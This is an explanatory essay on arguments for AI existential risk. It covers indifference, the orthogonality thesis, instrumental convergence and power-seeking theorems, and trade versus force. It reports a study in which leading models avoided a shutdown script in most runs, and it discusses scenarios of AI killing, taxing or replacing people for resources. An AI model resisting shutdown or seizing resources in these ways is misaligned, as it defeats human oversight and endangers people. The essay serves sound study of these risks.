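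In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, meaning systems that can learn, act independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from real-world feedback, which would limit its speed. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Their case against P1 is thus mostly a forecast that the systems it describes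 are a long way off, and it gives much less reason to think that people could resist such systems if they existed.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects a different defence, in which everyone has an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of one dominant system, but against a coordinated group of AIs it works only if the assistants keep serving their owners.

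Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed LeCun's argument and many others in *Why They Disagree*, using language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and traced the disagreements mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but disagree about such things as how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures.

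### Current abilities and forecasts

AI passed the best people at Go years ago. Its progress elsewhere is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues consider measurements of AI's abilities imprecise and often wrong. Both camps in the joint statement of November 2025 agreed that test scores are a poor guide to how useful a system is in practice. They thought AI might beat human experts on most of the standard tests by 2027 or 2028, but they would not have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

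Rendall and colleagues point out that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They say this is arguably the early stage of a process in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. If that process continues, it will be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, by their own account.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by Rendall and colleagues to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that recent events are undermining Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. On persuasion, it cites a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. This bears directly on P1, because many of the imagined routes to takeover depend on persuading people to help.

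Current systems are superhuman in several fields but not in most, and no public model is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described superintelligence as only a theoretical possibility. There is no sign that any current system could overpower humanity, but the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would also have shown no sign of that ability while they were weak.

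Expected dates for AI that outperforms people at nearly everything have moved much closer. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, implied a 50% chance by 2047. In the joint statement of November 2025, the three *AI 2027* contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the same statement, expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected AI to match the best humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few thought it already had. None of these figures is a forecast of when AI could defeat humanity, which also depends on how many copies are running, what they control and whether they would cooperate.

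The risk also depends on how long AI stays near human level before going far beyond it. MIRI expects that period to be short, and notes that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A critic commenting on MIRI's essay replied that Go is unusual, and that AI had not overtaken people as quickly at chess or at writing code. The critic thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if AIs of roughly human ability were around for three years before much stronger ones, because people would have that time to study them and use them for safety research. A defender of the essay doubted that anyone could predict what such a period would be like well enough to rely on it.

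## Indifference and incidental harm

P1 is about what a superhuman system could do, and P2 is about its goal, which may give human welfare no weight. A system with such a goal need not be evil, or too stupid to notice the people in its way.

### What indifference is

Suppose every outcome has two parts: *h*, which is how well people fare, and *x*, which is everything else. A system with goal U is indifferent if

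U(*x*, *h*) = U(*x*, *h*′)

for every *x* and every pair *h* and *h*′. Two futures that differ only in what happens to people then get the same score.

An indifferent system does not necessarily ignore people, because what happens to them usually affects *x*. A paperclip maker that depends on human miners will feed them to keep them working, just as it oils its drills, and it will stop once robots are cheaper. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares compares people in this position to horses. Before the car, being useful was enough for a horse to survive. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and Soares says the ones that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around.

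The formula for the expected score, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), helps to distinguish indifference from malice, ignorance and incompetence. In a malicious system, U falls as people do better, so the system will give up resources to hurt them. An indifferent system would have no reason to harm people on a planet it has no use for, but a malicious one would. An ignorant system has the wrong probabilities. It may value people highly and still poison a river because it predicts that the chemical is harmless, but it will stop when someone corrects the prediction. An indifferent system may have predicted every death accurately, so the same correction would not stop it. An incompetent system chooses actions that score badly by its own measure. Better planning makes it safer if its goal is good, but makes an indifferent system more dangerous.

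Misuse is also different, because someone wanted the harm. Bostrom separated misuse from error in the 2003 paper that contains the paperclip example. He described two ways people might fail to give a superintelligence a philanthropic goal. Its creators might decide to build it to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. The paperclip maker comes from a mistake of this kind. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference article on the example, paperclips make a good illustration because hardly anyone would build such a machine and paperclips arouse little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

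Many readers take the paperclip example as a story about a careless instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant it to show that an AI might internally develop a goal that nobody gave it and that looks arbitrary to people. Bostrom's 2003 wording fits the first reading better, but the machine is equally indifferent to people in both. Strict indifference means giving human interests a weight of exactly zero, and whether training would produce that is a separate question.

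### Hostile, instrumental and incidental harm

Harm is hostile if it is the system's aim, instrumental if it is a means to the aim, and incidental if it is a by-product. One way to tell them apart is to ask how the plan would turn out if nobody were hurt. It would fail if the harm was hostile, work less well or not at all if the harm was instrumental, and work just as well if the harm was incidental. An indifferent system never does hostile harm, but it can do the other two kinds. The machine that covers the continents with computers does incidental harm when its waste heat kills people, and instrumental harm when it kills the engineer who might switch it off.

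Yudkowsky's line about atoms, the most quoted sentence about indifferent machines, is accurate about indifference but isn't strictly about incidental harm. Suppose a system takes human bodies apart for their carbon. It has no use for the deaths themselves, and carbon from coal would serve its goal equally well. But the plan is to take people apart, so it can't be carried out without hurting them, and the harm is instrumental. Now suppose that a system covers the land around farms with tall solar collectors, the crops fail in the shade, and people starve. These deaths are a by-product, because the collectors would produce just as much electricity if the people found other food.

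Soares's reasons why an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone involve both instrumental and incidental harm. It might burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The harm would be instrumental for people whose bodies it burned and incidental for people who starved because the crops were gone. It might also enclose the sun in solar collectors, which would incidentally freeze the Earth. Or it might kill people because they had already built one superintelligence and could build another to compete with it. This harm is instrumental, and it depends on people being capable enough to be a nuisance.

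Instrumental harm can look hostile. For example, a system might destroy a city to frighten other countries into surrendering, but it would have no reason to do so if they had already surrendered.

Christiano, replying to Soares's essay, thought it possible that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for resources, but he considered three other scenarios more likely. AIs at war with one another might take resources from people in order to win. Fairly weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats. And some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth specifically into a data centre, or simply disliking people, which is the only one of these cases that involves hostility. He also found it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate than that an AI would kill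 people by enclosing the sun. Christiano calls all killing for resources incidental, even when the resource is people's bodies, so much of this debate uses the word more loosely.

What would protect people depends on why they are in danger. Someone in danger from a by-product may be able to move away or adapt. A system that kills people because they are a threat has no such reason once they are harmless, although it may still harm them as a by-product, for example by putting up solar collectors. If the system wants their atoms, moving away or being harmless helps little, and people survive only if they are worth more to it alive.

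### The orthogonality thesis

P2 requires that a system can be both extremely capable and indifferent. Bostrom (2012) argued for this in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

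By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The argument for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. In the formula, intelligence is used to estimate the probabilities and search through the possible actions, and neither task determines U. Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

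The philosopher Leonard Dung finds some support for the thesis in current training methods. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function and the system learns to score well on it. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this works for almost any reward function, as long as the reward isn't too rare. For example, game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, people could infer something about a superintelligence's goals from its abilities.

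#### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

A moral realist, who believes that there are objective truths about right and wrong, might object that a superintelligence would discover these truths and act on them. This objection also depends on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Otherwise the machine might know what is right without being motivated to do it. Dung, who takes this version of the argument from Olle Häggström, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

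Bostrom's reply depends on his narrow definition of intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, and Bostrom does not dispute it, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty it would need to grasp moral truths fully. Bostrom also cites David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view would defeat the objection, but the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for example if some other desire were strong enough to override the motivation that the moral belief supplied.

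Dung accepts even the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument. He imagines someone who writes excellent papers on moral philosophy and feels no pull to behave well. An internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but says they aren't really making moral judgements and are perhaps only using "ought" to report what other people call obligatory. Similarly, if a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

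A realist could answer that a machine without real moral knowledge is not superintelligent, since Bostrom's 2003 definition includes "general wisdom". That may be right, but P1 only requires that the machine can overpower people, and a machine could do that without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. When Yudkowsky put his list of claims to Caplan in 2016, his version of the orthogonality thesis included the assumption that moral internalism is false. If Bostrom and Dung are right, he did not need it, because the thesis can be true whether or not internalism is.

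#### Would it revise its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that people will lose control assumes general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis assumes only skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon are willing to accept each claim in its own sense, but they say the two then don't form a valid argument. They think the orthogonality thesis is implausible for general intelligence, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, and they ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

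Dung answers that the system could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to change it, since a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. People do seem to change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might differ. People's final goals might really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Alternatively, training might fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning. The first explanation is a little too convenient, since almost any apparent change in goals could then count as a new means to an old end. The second is more persuasive, but it depends on how developers build the system.

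Taking control also probably does not require general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. They point out that a chess program knows nothing beyond its board, and ask how such a skill could become a threat. But a definition of intelligence that they quote refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", which goes far beyond a chessboard. A system with that ability would have to predict people's moral reactions, but it could treat them merely as facts to plan around.

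Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues in more detail that a superintelligence would be good. He begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear, for example, whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the system has turned all the paper into clips. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the system has to work out its own final goal. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and possible goals. Coherence includes cooperating with its future selves and copies, and for software there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between its earlier versions and its human designers. The system would therefore treat the designers' purposes as relevant to its own, and would make clips that people can use. By the same reasoning,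 it would go on to take account of everyone's goals, which Petersen considers close to ethical reasoning.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from the designers' purposes to the system's own. A system could learn exactly why people wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He adds that his argument may not cover systems with simple goals, which would not have to be learned.

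### How an optimiser destroys what its goal leaves out

An indifferent system can cause damage because it often changes things that its goal leaves out. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell's explanation that if an outcome has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". One of those variables may be something people care about. For example, Arbital's *Edge instantiation* points out that the way to get the largest number of smiles is to make each smile as small as possible. The goal doesn't specify small smiles, but making them smaller leaves room for more.

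People leave things out of a request because they rule out plans they would find appalling without noticing, so the request sounds safe to them. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the example of someone who wants their elderly mother out of a burning building. A human helper might refuse, but would never consider blowing up the building, which would also get her out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's point into a theorem. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and more of any attribute is better for people. The attributes draw on a shared budget, which limits how much of everything the world can contain. Each attribute also has a minimum level. A human gives a robot a proxy goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

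If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the world could not have been in its final state. The robot can do this without knowing that the omitted attribute exists.

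An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it gives about 7.1 to each of those and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14. People lose almost a third of the utility they could have had, which is bad but not catastrophic.

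Their main theorem is that the robot will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. Given a few technical assumptions, the second condition holds if attributes have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit brings people less benefit for the resources it uses, with that benefit shrinking towards zero. The theorem holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

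Several of these assumptions are debatable for a real superintelligence. Human survival can clearly fall far enough, since a planet can become uninhabitable, but the model also assumes that the robot optimises without limit and that its goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be avoided if the robot holds unmentioned attributes constant or, under further conditions, if people keep revising the proxy. The shared budget is the most important assumption, because the system gains nothing by reducing an omitted value that takes up no resources it can use. The theorem therefore applies to people only if they compete with the system for resources.

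A modest target may also seem to avoid the problem. Stuart Armstrong examined this case in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, using an AI that makes widgets. If it wants as many as possible, taking over the world beats running an efficient factory. If it only wants 15, the factory appears to be enough. But suppose its score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, and accidents sometimes change production. Its expected score is then

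−var(*v*) − (E(*v*) − 15)²

An average of 15 makes the second term zero and leaves the variance, which measures how much production fluctuates. If the variance were 4, the score would be −4. The system could bring this closer to zero by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. It could never gain more than 4 points, whereas a system whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible can always gain more. A small penalty for disruption might therefore restrain the system with the target of 15, but if its goal is only to maximize this score, even a tiny gain is enough reason to take these steps.

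### How much concern would be enough

The simplest case has two attributes, the land a system leaves to people and the land it keeps. Out of *T* units, the system leaves *h* to people, who need 20 to survive, and values the *T* − *h* units that it keeps. If it gives people no weight, its score is highest at *h* = 0.

Suppose the system does care about people, and values each unit of land left to them at *w* and each unit it keeps at 1. Its score is (T − *h*) + *wh*, or T − (1 − *w*)*h*. For any *w* below 1, every unit left to people lowers the score, so the best *h* is still 0. A system with *w* = 0.9 isn't indifferent by the definition above, but it takes all the land, just as an indifferent system would.

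Now suppose that the first units left to people count for a great deal and later ones for less. The logarithm has this shape, so let the system maximise

(T − *h*) + *w* ln *h*

Leaving one more unit loses 1 and gains about *w*/*h*. The loss and gain are equal when *h* = *w*, for any T larger than *w*. With *w* = 1, the system leaves one unit and everyone dies. With *w* = 20, it leaves 20 units, which is just enough, whether it has a thousand units or a million.

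Other forms of concern give different results. The system might add a fixed bonus to its score if people have enough land to survive, or it might apply the logarithm to its own share as well. In the second case, it would give people a fixed fraction of the total.

| What the system maximises | Land left if T = 1,000 | Land left if T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| T − *h* | 0 | 0 |
| (T − *h*) + 0.9*h* | 0 | 0 |
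| (T − *h*) + ln *h* | 1 | 1 |
| (T − *h*) + 20 ln *h* | 20 | 20 |
| (T − *h*), plus 21 if *h* is at least 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.999 ln(T − *h*) + 0.001 ln *h* | 1 | 1,000 |

The form of the concern therefore matters as well as its size. The bonus of 21 saves people in both worlds, although it is only about 0.002% of what the system can score in the large one. The 0.9 in the second row looks much more generous than that bonus but saves nobody. In the last row, people get a thousandth of the land, which leaves them plenty in the large world but kills them in the small one.

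All of these formulas assume that the system cares about actual people. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He doubts that this would save anyone, because the system might use the land for imitations of humans that fit its preferences better than people do.

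## Why most goals would compete with people for resources

A system that gives people no weight might still leave them alone if it had no use for anything they have. According to P3, this is unlikely because more resources and less interference are useful for most goals. Omohundro (2008) made an early case for this view in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system would tend to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, even if its goal sounded harmless.

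Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. An instrumental value is something worth having as a means to a further goal. Bostrom called such a value convergent if having it would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that convergent values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list of these values is much like Omohundro's, but adds better technology.

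### Useful, sought, and sought at people's expense

The philosopher David Thorstad questions Bostrom's inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together. Applied to resources, they are:

- Resources would help most agents achieve their goals.
- Most capable agents would try to acquire resources.
- They would try to acquire so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future.

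P3 claims only that resources are useful. For people to die, a system would have to take the resources they need, and it might not, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail. Thorstad could also use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

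If P2 is true, most of Thorstad's reasons no longer apply, but Gallow's still do. A system that gives human welfare no weight won't hold back out of concern for its victims, but it still has to consider the downsides of the robbery and whether it would work. Gallow warns against assuming that these downsides are small for a superintelligence. How bad they are depends on the system's goals, which nobody knows in advance.

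### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out when an agent that is indifferent to people would take their resources. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, one of which contains people. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, where its actions use up resources or produce more. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region's final state, but the final state of the people's region doesn't affect the total.

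Their main theorem applies to an agent that is indifferent to what happens in the people's region. Every optimal plan for this agent extracts resources from the region if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to extract them without permanently losing the resources it uses to do so. Second, the extracted resources must allow a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, where *u* is the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without them. A plan that leaves the region alone is then not optimal, because it scores at most *u* elsewhere and the agent would lose nothing by extracting the region's resources. The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

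Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip another bit. Suppose the people's region reads 0110 and doesn't affect the agent's score, while a second region reads 0000 and each 1 there is worth a point. Using only the second region, the agent can burn two bits and flip the other two to score 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four bits in the second region and score 4.

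An agent that values 1s in the people's region also interferes with the region, burning or flipping the 0s until at most one remains, whether or not the people needed them.

The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that more energy elsewhere wouldn't protect people. A system trying to acquire as much as possible will take the Earth's resources too, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They think a net loss is unlikely, because people already extract more resources from the Earth than they use in doing so.

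The theorem is weaker than the example because it guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it takes everything. It also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan and stands outside the universe it acts on. Only the final state counts in this model, so delay carries no penalty, and an agent that needed to act quickly might behave differently.

### Keeping options open

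Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took a different approach and counted goals. A small decision graph illustrates their central idea. A system can either let people switch it off or stay on and then choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. There are 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes, including being switched off, and each outcome comes first in six.

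| First move | Outcomes still possible | Rankings in which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Let people switch it off | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Stay on | A, B or C | 18 of 24 |

Staying on leads to three outcomes and is the better move for three quarters of the rankings. If it led to 99 outcomes, it would be better for 99% of the rankings. Staying on is therefore better for most goals, even though none of them is about survival.

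Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. They write a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a reward, and γ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The power of being in state *s* is then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it picks. Its power is then 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 when it is on, because when on it can pick the best of three outcomes, and the largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4.

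The theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among states, so they don't require rewards to be random. If one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. "Most goals" means most of these rearrangements, regardless of how often developers would produce each one.

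The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. Turner (2022) relaxed the optimality assumption in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making procedures, and they became more common as more power was at stake.

None of this directly concerns taking resources from people. The graph contains no people, and A, B and C might be three harmless hobbies. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

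### Premises that the theorems don't supply

Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophe depends on this conjecture, and that the theorems don't support it. An agent with power in Turner's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the agent is dangerous.

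Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the system can enter but never leave. If Dreamland offers nine outcomes, such as counting different numbers of sheep, there are 12 outcomes in all, and entering Dreamland is best in 75% of rankings. If the counting argument works, engineers can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. He thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely value all nine states about equally, in which case the number of states in the model is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

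His other objection is that counting rearranged goals doesn't show how likely each one is. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two outcomes produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, training might make some goals far more probable than others.

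The argument also needs a premise about how badly misaligned a system is. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect agents that care far too little about people losing power, or that want something else strongly enough to outweigh that concern. P2 assumes the extreme case, in which the system gives no weight to people losing power, so this objection is about how often P2 would be true.

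Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random, and he still finds little support for catastrophe. He imagines an agent that gives every possible course of the world its own random score, with no bias towards any of them. In a single choice between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, that preserve its current goals, or that allow more choices later.

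The bias against chance arises because the expected score of an option with uncertain results is an average over many possible worlds, which tends to make it middling. An option with a certain result is more likely to score very high or very low, and the highest-scoring option is chosen. The effect can be modest, as in one of Gallow's examples, where the three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

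The bias towards more choices agrees with the decision graph, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more later choices, so an agent with random goals will probably play. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, because agents keep forcing decisions on one another. Plans to gain power are more numerous than other plans but also less predictable, so two of the biases conflict, and Gallow says he has no idea which is stronger. The bias towards keeping one's goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

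Gallow's random goals, unlike the goals in P3, are almost never indifferent to people. If every world gets its own random score, two worlds that differ only in what happens to people will almost never score the same, though the agent may prefer either the better or the worse outcome for people. A paperclip maker is indifferent to people because it gives the same score to every world with the same number of paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem is about indifferent agents like this one and doesn't depend on how anyone samples goals. Gallow does show that we can't predict that an agent will take resources if we know nothing about its goals.

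Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, but also that none of these definitions ranks all of an agent's possible options. If an agent is choosing between money and knowledge, for example, neither may count as the more powerful option. Predictions are easier when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome could choose the one it prefers, so no other option would serve it better. A system as strong as P1 describes might have such an option, so the limits Tarsney identifies matter less for the original argument than for predictions about weaker systems.

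Experiments on shutdown offer some evidence about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Omohundro would predict that models stay on to finish a task, but the test gave them no opportunity to gain resources or do serious harm.

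### Limited goals, short-term goals and rules

Some goals give a system much less reason to take resources. The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applies only when extra resources make a better result possible, so it doesn't cover a system that can achieve its goal completely and with certainty. Certainty is hard to get, however, and the factory with the goal of making exactly 15 widgets could always use more resources to guard against accidents. A system could instead accept any plan that is good enough, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to Herbert Simon in 1956. They doubt that this would be safe, because one such plan is to build a powerful second AI that does the job.

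A short time horizon weakens the incentive to build up power. In the decision graph, a system that counts only the next step compares being off with being on, so A, B and C don't affect its choice. With random rewards, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its mind first would be irrational, since that would delay the milk. But an agent in a hurry may also take whatever resources are nearby.

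Other goals are about conduct rather than outcomes. A system might follow a rule against taking what belongs to others, even when breaking the rule would help with everything else it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model excludes such rules because its agent cares only about how each region ends up. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that depends on a similar assumption. It shows that an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably stop people from pressing its off button, but it applies only to agents that don't care whether they have tampered with the button.

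A system doesn't need extra power to obey a rule that it must never steal. But if the rule is worded as a goal about outcomes, such as minimizing theft in the world, the system could use power to prevent other people's thefts. A ban on stealing also wouldn't protect people from by-products such as waste heat.

### Trade or force

An AI that wants resources people own may do better by buying them than by stealing them. The economist Henry Thompson makes this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) for an AI that gives people no weight at all. In the paper's simplest case, the AI needs zinc for paperclips, and people own the zinc. Stealing is better for the AI than buying if nobody punishes the theft, but worse if somebody does. People will punish the theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it. If it does, the AI expects the penalty and buys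 the zinc.

Thompson then makes people's position progressively worse:

| People's position | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | It buys | Punishing costs people less than the theft |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival AI's territory | It takes only part of what they have | The AI is patient |
| They can't punish theft or leave | It taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep producing | The AI is patient |
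| They face an AI that gets only one chance to take | It pays in advance for future output, or ignores them | People produce only what they need until it pays |

Suppose an AI would get 40 units a year forever by taxing people. If it took everything instead, it would get 100 in the first year but only 10 in each later year, because people would have little reason to work. If the AI values each year at δ times the year before, taxing is worth 40/(1 − δ) and taking everything is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more.

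Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat" that keeps people productive. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't impose penalties, people can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. Even the outcomes he calls better include permanent taxation and slavery, so his argument is much more about human survival than about serving human interests.

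With these figures, people are safe because the AI earns little without their work. Suppose instead that it could replace them with machines and get 60 units a year from the same land and mines. With δ = 0.9, replacing people is worth 600 units and taxing them is worth 400, so the AI replaces them if the change costs less than 200. With δ = 0.5, the values are 120 and 80, so the change has to cost less than 40. A more patient AI is therefore more likely to get rid of people, although patience protected them in the earlier case.

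Thompson partly answers this by arguing that even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave routine work to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. This works only while people are worth trading with, which depends on what else the AI could do with the resources that keep them alive. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades as long as trade gains it more than force does. They consider it reasonable to assume that trade gains more only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but the machine described in P1 is much more powerful.

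Trade also offers less protection against harmful by-products. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and has little reason to steal, but whose work does them serious harm, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if such a deal were easy enough to make and enforce. This would work only if the AI still wanted something that people could offer.

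## The comparison with species that humans drove extinct

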